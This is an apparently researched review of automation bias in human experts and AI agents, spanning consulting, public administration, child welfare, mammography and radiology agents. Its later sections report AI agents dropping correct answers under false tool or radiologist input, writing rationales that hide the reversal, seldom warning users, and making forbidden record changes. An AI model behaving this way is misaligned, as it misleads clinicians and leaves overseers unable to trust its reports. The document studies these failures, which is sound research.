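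Unlike court records, an experiment at Boston Consulting Group had a comparison group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic work and randomly decided who could use the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. Some of those with access also received short training in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe and planned its launch. GPT-4 was good at this. Consultants who used it completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

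The others had to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the best growth prospects. They received a spreadsheet of financial figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The figures alone suggested a plausible but wrong answer, and the consultants needed details from the interviews to find the right one. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong but a careful consultant could get it right.

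| Consultants | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| Without GPT-4 | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70% |
| With GPT-4 and training | 60% |

Based on the unaided group's results, at least 17% of the consultants who would have answered correctly without GPT-4 answered incorrectly with it. Among those who had both GPT-4 and the training, the figure was at least 29%. Wrong advice had a similar effect on doctors. The training did not protect the consultants, perhaps because it focused more on using the tool than on doubting it.

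Graders also gave higher ratings to the written justifications of consultants who used GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the work by its prose would have had less reason to question it.

*GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025) later examined chat logs from the experiment. When consultants questioned an answer or pointed out a mistake, GPT-4 often gave more arguments for its original answer. Asking a model to defend its work is therefore a poor substitute for checking the interviews and the spreadsheet, as the Louisiana lawyer found with his quotations.

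The accuracy figures come from an experiment with a 2023 model, and a current one might solve the brand case easily. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble product-development work and found that individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This supports the finding about the shoe task. But the researchers did not design a task that the model would fail, so the experiment does not show whether professionals have become better at resisting wrong answers.

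### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no general deference to algorithms (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that could contradict it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

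In the first experiment, 605 members of the public followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result and also tested *selective adherence*, accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person.

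An average reliance rate would hide this unequal treatment. In a hypothetical example, one group of people follows half of the negative predictions about minority teachers and half of those about an equal number of other teachers. A second group follows 60% of those about the minority teachers and 40% of those about the others. Both groups follow half of the predictions overall, but the second treats the teachers unequally.

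The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They did not defer more to the algorithm either, but they showed no selective adherence. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from members of the public, and the effect is not proven for officials. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. The scandal may also have made them more careful in answering the survey, or the effect in the second experiment may not be robust.

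These results, like those of Gaube and colleagues, show only that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. Participants may still have relied too much on both, and there was no group without a prediction to compare them with.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The strongest evidence that professionals can resist a faulty tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 to estimate how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home.

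After the launch, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions screeners had made about real families.

The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. For example, among reports with the same high displayed score, they were less likely to order an investigation when the correct score would have been lower. They did this even for the highest scores, where the default was to investigate and a supervisor had to approve any exception.

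A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool would have shown with correct inputs. Even the corrected score only predicts removal from home, not whether a child was being abused. The study therefore shows that screeners noticed faulty inputs, or at least reached judgements that did not depend on them, but not that every override was good for the child.

A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), examined four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviewed the workers. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers reduced the gap to 9%, and said they looked at the family's situation as a whole and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm could not take into account. This is nearly the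 opposite of selective adherence, though a smaller gap does not by itself prove that the individual decisions were more accurate.

### Why the screeners did better

The settings differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can isolate a cause.

| | Work the person still did | How to find the error | When a mistake came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Edited a draft | Open and read the cited case | When an opponent or judge noticed, if ever |
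| Consultants | Questioned and edited the model's analysis | Redo the analysis | Not during the experiment |
| Participants in the Dutch surveys | Weighed a prediction against other information | Compare the two | Never, as the cases were fictional |
| Child-welfare screeners | Took the call and looked into the family's history | Compare the score with what they had learned | Perhaps if someone reported the family again |

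The effort of checking explains part of the pattern. To check the recommendation, consultants would have had to do most of the original job, and Lyell and Coiera expected automation bias under that condition. Effort explains the lawyers' over-reliance less well, because an invented case takes seconds to expose.

Feedback does not seem to explain the screeners' success. Software developers can run a program and often see it fail within minutes, but a screener who closes a case may never learn what happened to the child. Lawyers can also file an invented quotation, hear nothing about it, and conclude that checking is unnecessary.

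People in Skitka's experiments made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy, but accountability does not always prevent over-reliance. Lawyers are personally responsible for everything they file, yet hundreds have filed invented material, perhaps because a deadline feels more pressing than a possible sanction. The screeners needed permission to depart from the tool's highest scores but not to follow them, which encouraged them to rely on it.

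The most likely explanation is that the screeners had their own information and routinely used it in their job. They had heard the caller and could look up records, so a strange score conflicted with what they already knew. The consultants also had the interview notes, and the lawyers could have opened the cases, but the AI had already done the work that would have required reading them. If this is right, a tool that adds a score to an investigation is safer than one that replaces the investigation with a draft. No study has tested this by giving the same professionals both kinds of tool.

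Confidence may also affect whether people use the information they have. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza summarise the survey as showing that confident users also verified less.

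But nobody watched these workers or tested whether their output was right. People may trust AI most on easy tasks where it rarely fails and little thought is needed, in which case checking less is sensible. They may also misjudge how much they checked, like the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

The screeners' advantage probably has limits too. The fault affected inputs they could check against the call and the records. If the tool had instead given the wrong weight to a correct fact, such as a parent's past use of public services, they would have seen nothing out of place.

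## Results from working clinics and the effect on skill

The child-welfare screeners were deciding about real families when their tool failed, whereas most experiments with wrong AI advice use test cases. Harm in practice is hard to predict from those experiments, because some of the differences could increase it and others could reduce it. Errors are rarer in clinics than in the experiments, so there are fewer chances for them to mislead clinicians, but clinicians may also check less. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but less careful when many are waiting. Researchers have to test the tools in clinics to find out whether patients end up better or worse off.

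### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence of net benefit comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial within the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system.

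The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start but saw the marks only after reading the images themselves. The table shows how this worked for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group, as reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

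| AI risk score | Radiologists reading | AI marks available | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | no | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | one | yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | two | yes | 2,875 | 208 |

Lång and colleagues wanted to use AI's biasing effect on the reader, which many designers try to prevent. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew the AI's score was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high.

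Two later papers give the results for the whole trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection, false alarms and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

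| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) systems never achieved similar results in routine screening.

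The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%. Interval cancers fell by 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result was narrowly within that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

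The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of that gap may be due to chance. If it isn't, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists would have found some of them at the next screening, and others might never have caused illness. All of them count as gains in sensitivity.

### What an average can hide

Radiologists in the trial did not automatically recall the women the AI flagged. The researchers had told them to recall every woman whose score was in the highest 1% or so, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Because the rate of false positives did not change, Lång and colleagues concluded that access to the AI did not seem to have introduced a harmful automation bias.

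But counting false positives can detect only commission errors. Cancers that radiologists passed over because of a low AI score would appear among the interval cancers, where they would be hard to recognise. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. At that rate, radiologists could have caught 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and standard screening would have missed a similar number without AI.

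Suppose the AI failed to mark 60 of the 420 cancers in its group, and this lowered radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues. The radiologists would have missed about 19 cancers that they would have found without AI. The trial would still have shown a net gain of 76 cancers if the AI had helped them find 95 others. It would have shown the same gain if the AI had caused no misses and helped them find 76. MASAI therefore shows that the AI's benefits outweighed any over-reliance, but it does not rule out an effect per error as large as the one in the laboratory.

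There are hints about where such losses might occur. Radiologists with AI found more invasive cancers of most types but fewer lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that a retrospective study did not support the idea that the AI tends to score these cancers low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined Norwegian mammograms and found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged, so the improvement was mostly in cancers that radiologists were already finding.

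Researchers could measure the losses more directly by running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, which it did not analyse during the trial. They could compare how often radiologists in each group found the cancers that the AI scored low. Because the researchers assigned women to the groups at random, these cancers should be equally hard to see in both. The comparison would still mix the effect of radiologists relying on the AI with the effect of having fewer readers, since examinations with low scores had only one reader in the AI group and two in the control group.

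### A chatbot before the specialist

Tests of language models in working clinics are rarer than the vignette trials. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested the chatbot PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. Patients in two of the three groups spent about three and a half minutes telling PreA about their symptoms, either alone or with help from staff. PreA, which ran on a small OpenAI model, then wrote a report with a medical history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read the report just before seeing the patient. For the control group, they saw only the patient's age and sex.

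Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes in the control group. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, so they still saved roughly a minute per patient. They also rated the reports much more helpful than the control group's.

Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments instead of reasoning for themselves. They took 876 of the specialists' clinical notes, 576 of them about patients who had used PreA, and trained a program on two thirds of the 876 to tell the assisted notes from the rest. If specialists had been copying the reports, the program should have recognised the assisted notes in the remaining third.

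They scored the program by F1, which combines precision (the share of notes it called assisted that really were) with recall (the share of assisted notes it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program scored 0.57, which is no better than chance. About two thirds of the notes were assisted, so tossing a coin for each note would give a precision of about 0.66 and a recall of 0.5, which also produces a score of 0.57. Tao and colleagues also found no significant differences in the text of the histories and examinations or in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call the result "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

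This is good evidence that specialists did not copy text, but they had little opportunity to, because the researchers showed them the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into their notes. A specialist who accepted a diagnosis from the phone would have typed it in the usual few words, so the note would look like any other.

The test is also insensitive to the cases that matter most for over-reliance, in which a specialist follows a wrong report. When a report is right, a specialist who follows it and one who reasons independently will often write the same diagnosis, so only wrong reports can distinguish them. If 10% of the reports were wrong and specialists followed half of those, about ten of the roughly 192 assisted notes in the test would contain a mistake copied from the report. These mistakes would be spread over many specialties and written in ordinary medical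 language, and the program had no way to identify them.

Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for decision-making, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Its diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases, and clear disagreement was rare. In most of the other cases, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Agreement alone does not show influence, which Tao and colleagues could have measured as the Madrid study of family doctors did, by letting control patients use the chatbot and withholding the report.

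The trial did not establish which diagnoses were correct, so the shorter consultations are also ambiguous. Specialists may have saved time by not repeating questions the patient had already answered, or they may have skipped questions that would have exposed a mistake in the report.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A trial that compares assisted and unassisted care over a few months can also miss the slower loss of skill through disuse. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a search of four databases up to August 2026 that found only one study measuring this loss directly. In it, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They counted only procedures done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

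The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding one were still about 31% lower.

The study had no comparison group of centres that carried on without AI, so the fall in detection might have been due to fewer adenomas among later patients, seasonal changes or some other trend at the centres. Each endoscopist did only about 34 unassisted procedures in the second period, too few to show whose performance had changed. Endoscopists who had grown used to prompts might also have looked less carefully without them rather than lost skill, in which case their detection could recover within weeks.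 The review's search found no replication, so this is preliminary evidence from a single study.

Even if the loss is real, patients as a whole might still benefit. In two randomised trials covered by the same review, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If that share falls by 6 points whenever the AI is off, a centre that used AI in more than roughly 30–40% of procedures would still find adenomas in more patients overall. Patients examined without AI would be worse off.

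MASAI offers a rough check on whether radiologists lose skill too. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both the AI group and the control group, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, the control group's detection rate should have fallen. Lång and colleagues put the programme's usual rate at 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group's was 5.0, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 5.6. A relative fall as large as the one in Poland would have lowered it to about 4.0. However, two radiologists read each control mammogram, and the second could have made up for a decline in the first. Because the die assigned their sessions, all the radiologists also kept practising regularly without AI, which would not happen in many clinics.

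### From lost skill to over-reliance

Professionals need some independent idea of the right answer to notice that a tool is wrong. If routine use of AI weakens that judgement, they may miss errors they would once have noticed. The tool then seems more reliable than it is, which gives them even less reason to check it.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain separately. Eye-tracking experiments found that radiologists search images differently with AI on the screen, although the changes were sometimes very small. The Polish study is the only direct evidence that months of use reduce unaided performance. There is more evidence that people with less expertise follow wrong advice more often, as the inexperienced radiologists did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But these studies compared experts with beginners, who never had the skill. An expert who has lost some of it may still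 recognise a gross error. Expertise did not always protect people either, as the experienced British screening readers showed. On the last step, the fall in rejected findings in the blood-clot study could reflect either growing over-reliance or justified trust.

A direct test would follow clinicians working with and without AI for a year or more, and give both groups the same wrong advice at the start and the end. If the AI group accepted more of it by the end and had also become worse at judging cases alone, lost skill would be a plausible cause. Lång and colleagues warned that good trial results could encourage over-reliance as radiologists came to trust the AI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust may have helped raise the gain in detection from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Both could be right, because trusting the AI helps radiologists when it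 has found a cancer but does harm when it has missed one.

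## How a tool's error passes through an agent

In nearly all the studies so far, the tool's output went straight to a person. A tool-using agent receives the output first, and may correct it, ignore it or build on it before a doctor sees anything. Whether an error reaches the final report therefore depends on the agent as well as the doctor.

### One chest CT, step by step

Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, describe an agent that writes reports on CT scans of the chest. At its centre is a fairly small language model with 14 billion parameters. This model works only with text, so all its information about the scan comes from ten tools. A report takes shape as follows:

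1. A user asks for a report on a scan.
2. The agent calls CT-Chat, a model that reads whole CT scans, and receives a draft.
3. The agent takes an item from a nine-part checklist, such as the airways or the heart, and chooses a tool to check it. One tool gives probabilities for 18 diseases, others outline organs, and others answer questions about the scan.
4. The agent reads the result and updates a running list of preliminary findings.
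5. It repeats the last two steps until it has enough information.
6. It summarises the latest version of the list as the final report.

The agent's instructions warn that tools make mistakes and tell it to double-check findings, settle contradictions by majority agreement between the tools, and report only the consensus. A doctor who reads only the report would not learn that the tools had disagreed.

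In one published trace, CT-Chat's draft listed tiny nodules in both lungs. The disease classifier then gave nodules a probability of 43% and labelled them negative. The final report still included the nodules and left out the classifier's result. The trace does not include the correct answer, so the draft may have been right. The same report also contains the statement that "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present", which is almost the wording of the checklist. The doctor learns from it that the patient has some kind of device but not which one.

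CT-Chat also answers most of the questions the agent asks to check the draft. If it misreads a shadow when it writes the draft, it may misread the same shadow again when questioned, so its agreement with the draft is weak evidence that the draft is correct.

The checking improved the reports, but many errors remained. The average F1 score across the 18 diseases was 5.8 points higher than for CT-Chat alone, a relative gain of 35.4%, which implies a rise from about 16 to 22 out of 100.

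### A trachea in the wrong place

The similarly named *RadAgents* (2026) describes a different system, in which several language-model agents share the work of reading chest X-rays. One of its traces shows a tool's error from beginning to end.

The user asked whether the patient's trachea, or windpipe, was in the midline. The first agent passed the question to an airway agent, which called a tool to outline the trachea. The tool outlined it well, but then applied a simple rule to the position of the outline's centre and wrongly returned "midline". It also reported success, because it had run without a fault, and the airway agent passed the result on.

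A third agent, which combines the results, sent the same question to a model that examines the whole image, and that model's answer was that the trachea deviated to the right. Because this conflicted with the earlier result, the system retrieved three similar X-rays with their reports. Two of the reports described a trachea deviated to the right. The system's final answer was "deviated to the right", with high confidence.

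The correction depended on a second tool that did not make the same mistake. If both had returned "midline", the agent would have had no conflict to resolve. The agent's stated reasoning is also weaker than its confidence suggests. The X-rays it retrieved came from other patients, and it blamed the tool's error on the patient being rotated, although no step in the trace had measured rotation. Rotation can also make a central trachea look displaced.

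The developers chose this trace as a demonstration, and the system often does worse. In a test of 100 cases, the tools or agents disagreed in 38. The system resolved 10 of these conflicts when the combining agent used a model with 4 billion parameters, 17 with 8 billion (the default) and 23 with 30 billion. When the system retrieved three cases per question, 62% of the retrieved cases improved the answer and 14% made it worse.

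### Faulty tools and misleading documents

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested agents on 255 tasks in a simulated health record, such as finding a patient's test result or placing an order. They interfered with the tools in six ways:

- The tool no longer accepted a search term that used to work.
- The service was briefly unavailable.
- The tool returned an outdated result.
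- It returned another patient's data.
- It returned a preliminary result that conflicted with the final one.
- It timed out, leaving it unclear whether an order had gone through.

The researchers tested eight small open models, one of them in two settings. Depending on the model, agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a tool fault, on tasks they had solved when the tools worked. Some of the faults produced an obvious error message and the agent failed to recover, so these figures do not measure how often agents believe false information. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so bigger ones might cope better.

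The timeout has no safe automatic response. If the order went through, repeating it creates a duplicate, and if it did not, failing to repeat it leaves the patient without what was ordered. One model created 51 duplicates in 60 such cases when it followed a policy of retrying, and five when it did not.

Zhan and colleagues then added software between the agent and its tools. The software checked that data belonged to the right patient and came from an authoritative source, and it checked the record before repeating an order. On the tasks each model could complete when there were no faults, success rose by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. In three of four models, the software worked better than telling the agent to make the same checks. However, four of the nine configurations made more forbidden changes to patient records with the software than without it. When a completed order was slow to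 appear in the record, all four models tested failed every time.

An agent can also make mistakes when all its tools work. In October 2026, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues gave six agents invented radiology paperwork to complete (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*). In one scenario, a CT scan had unexpectedly shown a blood clot in the lungs, and there was no record that anyone had told the patient's doctors. According to the report on an earlier X-ray, someone had phoned them about a different finding, fluid around the lung. One agent tried to list the fluid in its CT summary as a finding that had been communicated, which could have suggested that the doctors already knew the CT results.

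When the agents had only basic access controls, 19.4% of their attempts contained at least one high-severity error. When the researchers planted a misleading document, the agents opened it in 83% of attempts, whether or not they then made a mistake, and 58% of the false statements cited it. The agents usually found the relevant document but misjudged it. A genuine citation does not prove that the source supports the statement, as was also true of the real cases in the Farris brief.

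### Agents that abandon a correct answer

A pilot experiment from August 2026 by Roy and colleagues resembles the two-step experiments with people. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, first from the image alone and then again after the researchers introduced a finding that was the opposite of the truth. In one condition, the finding was the output of an image-analysis tool that the model could call. In another, it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

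The last two columns of the table include only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so every switch is a commission error.

| Model | Correct from the image alone | Switched after the false tool output | Switched after the false "radiologist" claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) |
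| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

Opus 5 was misled least by the false tool output, largely because it ignored the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's output was right or wrong. The paper's figures imply that it got at least four of the 18 questions wrong even when the tool's finding was right. A test that used only false outputs could not have distinguished this under-reliance from good judgement.

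The difference between the last two columns does not prove that the models defer more to radiologists than to tools. The tool's output came as structured data, and only if the model called the tool, while the radiologist's claim was always included as ordinary text. The models may have treated the claim as the user's opinion and agreed with it. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where only the label changed, doctors followed wrong advice about equally often under either label.

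In some cases, the model also never received the false output because it didn't call the tool. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases, and the study counted the other seven as successful resistance. It switched in three of those eight cases, or 37.5%.

The researchers planned to stop at 251 questions but ran only 20, so the percentages are very imprecise. All four models came from one company, and their reasoning settings differed. However, the direction of the difference was consistent. No model switched its answer to a question after the tool's output but kept it after the radiologist's claim.

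### Changes that the trace does not disclose

An agent's trace may not show a doctor where the agent changed its answer or why. In the pilot, each answer came with a one-sentence rationale. Roy and colleagues grouped the wrongly revised answers by model and condition, and used another language model to check whether the rationales mentioned any disagreement with the false finding. In ten of the 11 groups, none did, and in the other, two of 13 did. In each group, between 67% and 100% of the rationales cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer.

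In one case, Opus 5 had correctly written that both halves of the diaphragm had a normal domed shape, with no flattening to suggest overinflated lungs. After the false claim, it wrote of the same image that the lungs were overinflated and the dome shape was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone reading only the second rationale would not know that the model had reversed its finding, and would think that it and the radiologist had reached the same conclusion independently.

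These rationales were very short, and no person checked the labels that the second language model gave them. A reader could also detect the reversal by comparing the model's first and last answers, but an agent that calls its tools before committing to an answer leaves no first answer to compare.

RadAgent disclosed more, but still less than half the time. Roschewitz and colleagues added a hint to the request for each of 1,000 scans, such as a statement that the user thought the scan showed calcified artery walls. When the hint was false, RadAgent kept a correct answer in 83.7% of cases, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat alone. When a hint, true or false, changed the answer, RadAgent acknowledged it in 37.0% of cases and CT-Chat never did. The researchers treat the 37.0% as an upper limit because their labelling was imperfect. In the remaining cases, even a careful reader could not see from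 the trace that the hint had changed the answer.

### Search results, calculations and assurances

The problem extends beyond medical images. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with false but plausible outputs from three kinds of tool. For instance, in a search for the current German chancellor, they replaced the right name with Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

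| Tool | Final answer contained the false output | Same, for items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summary by another language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculation | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the better evidence of over-reliance, because accepting a search result can be sensible when the facts may have changed since the model's training, but that does not justify accepting a wrong calculation. Four more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, also abandoned 33% to 40% of their correct answers after receiving false search results.

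Errors from two tools did more damage. Yang and colleagues asked six models to look up facts and then calculate with them. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools worked and between 20% and 26% when both returned false outputs.

A model's full reasoning may reveal a problem that neither its final answer nor a one-sentence rationale mentions. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, provided their full reasoning. When they gave a false calculation as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

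The models were much more likely to accept a wrong calculation from a tool (40.2%) than the same figure from the user (1.8%). For search results, the source made little difference. Together with the pilot, these results suggest that agents don't consistently defer more to either tools or people.

The content of a tool's output also matters. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to find security flaws in code with the help of static analysis software, which examines code without running it. They added false assurances, which were notes that a missing safety check was present, and false alarms, which were notes that an existing check was missing.

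False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Missing prompts likewise misled the British screening readers more than false ones did. If medical agents behave this way too, a tool that wrongly returns "no nodule" may be more dangerous than one that reports a nonexistent nodule.

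Telling a model to be careful helped only a little in these studies. When Yang and colleagues instructed six of the models they tested to verify conflicting results, acceptance of false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and acceptance of false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. Liu and Gao's best instruction failed when they tried it on new code. A separate step in which the model checked each note against the code before the main audit worked better. It raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been due to chance.

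### Compounding and double counting

Even when each tool is reliable, an agent that uses several will often have at least one wrong intermediate finding. Suppose it calls four tools, each right in 95% of cases, and their errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81.5%

Nearly one case in five would therefore contain an error. With ten such tools, all would be right in only about 60% of cases. If the agent corrected half of each tool's errors, the share of error-free cases with four tools would rise to about 90%.

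Some of these errors, such as a slightly wrong measurement of a harmless cyst, might not affect the final answer. But if an agent outlines a nodule wrongly, checking the later measurement and guideline would not expose the mistake.

Real tools are rarely fully independent. If all four tools failed on exactly the same cases, all would be right 95% of the time, compared with 81.5% if their errors were independent. But on a yes-or-no question, they would all give the same wrong answer in the remaining 5%, so the agent couldn't detect the error by comparing them. Tools that fail on different cases give different answers more often, and those differences give the agent a chance to find the error.

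Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, found that each chest X-ray tool correctly classified some images that the others got wrong. An agent that always chose the right tool to follow would therefore beat the best single tool. It would sometimes have to follow the minority, which RadAgent's instruction to follow majority agreement discourages. Gan and colleagues instead trained their agent with a reward for overruling the majority when the majority was wrong.

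Dependence also affects how much confidence a second finding should add. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. An agent reports two findings, each five times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it (a likelihood ratio of 5). If the findings are independent given whether the patient has the disease, each multiplies the odds by five:

1:9 → 5:9 → 25:9, a probability of 25/34 = 73.5%

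But if the second finding merely restates the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 5:9:

5/14 = 35.7%

If the two partly overlap, the answer lies in between. A second finding that only doubled the odds would give 10:9, or 52.6%.

A doctor whose threshold for ordering a biopsy is 50% would order one after counting the restated finding twice, but not after counting it once. Radiologists also double-counted evidence when they treated an AI prediction as independent of their own reading of the X-ray. With an agent, the repetition may be harder to notice because the same finding can appear in a draft, in the answer to a checking question and in the report. To tell whether these are three pieces of evidence or one, the reader needs to know which model and which image or measurement each came from.

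## How experts respond to an agent's steps and final answers

Doctors can tell where an agent's findings came from only if they can see its steps. Seeing the steps might also help them catch a wrong measurement before it affects the recommendation. But a long record of searches, measurements and citations may make a wrong answer look as if someone has already checked it.

An agent's wrong step can affect an expert in several ways. Suppose an agent measures a 5 mm nodule as 8 mm, and a guideline recommends a follow-up scan for nodules of 6 mm or more. The radiologist may or may not notice the mistake. She may copy 8 mm into her report, or measure the nodule herself and write 5 mm. She may or may not order the scan.

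A wrong step can change an expert's decision without changing their finding. In the breast-imaging simulation described earlier, residents sometimes chose the right category but followed a wrong risk estimate when deciding what to do next. An experiment therefore has to record separately whether experts notice a wrong step, whether it changes their own finding and whether it changes their decision.

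### Physicians comparing traces

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three US physicians to judge AI output on 315 written cases with images, taken from sources such as examinations and textbooks. The researchers had run each case through three systems in June 2025: OpenAI's o3 with tools to search the literature, examine parts of an image and use clinical calculators; o3 without those tools; and GPT-4o, which answered without showing any reasoning. The physicians did not know which system had produced each output.

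One case shows how a trace can help. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a heart rate of 194. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. With tools, it at first recommended adenosine too. It then searched the guidelines, found that the drug can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma, and changed its recommendation to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician reading this trace could see why the recommendation had changed and look up the guideline.

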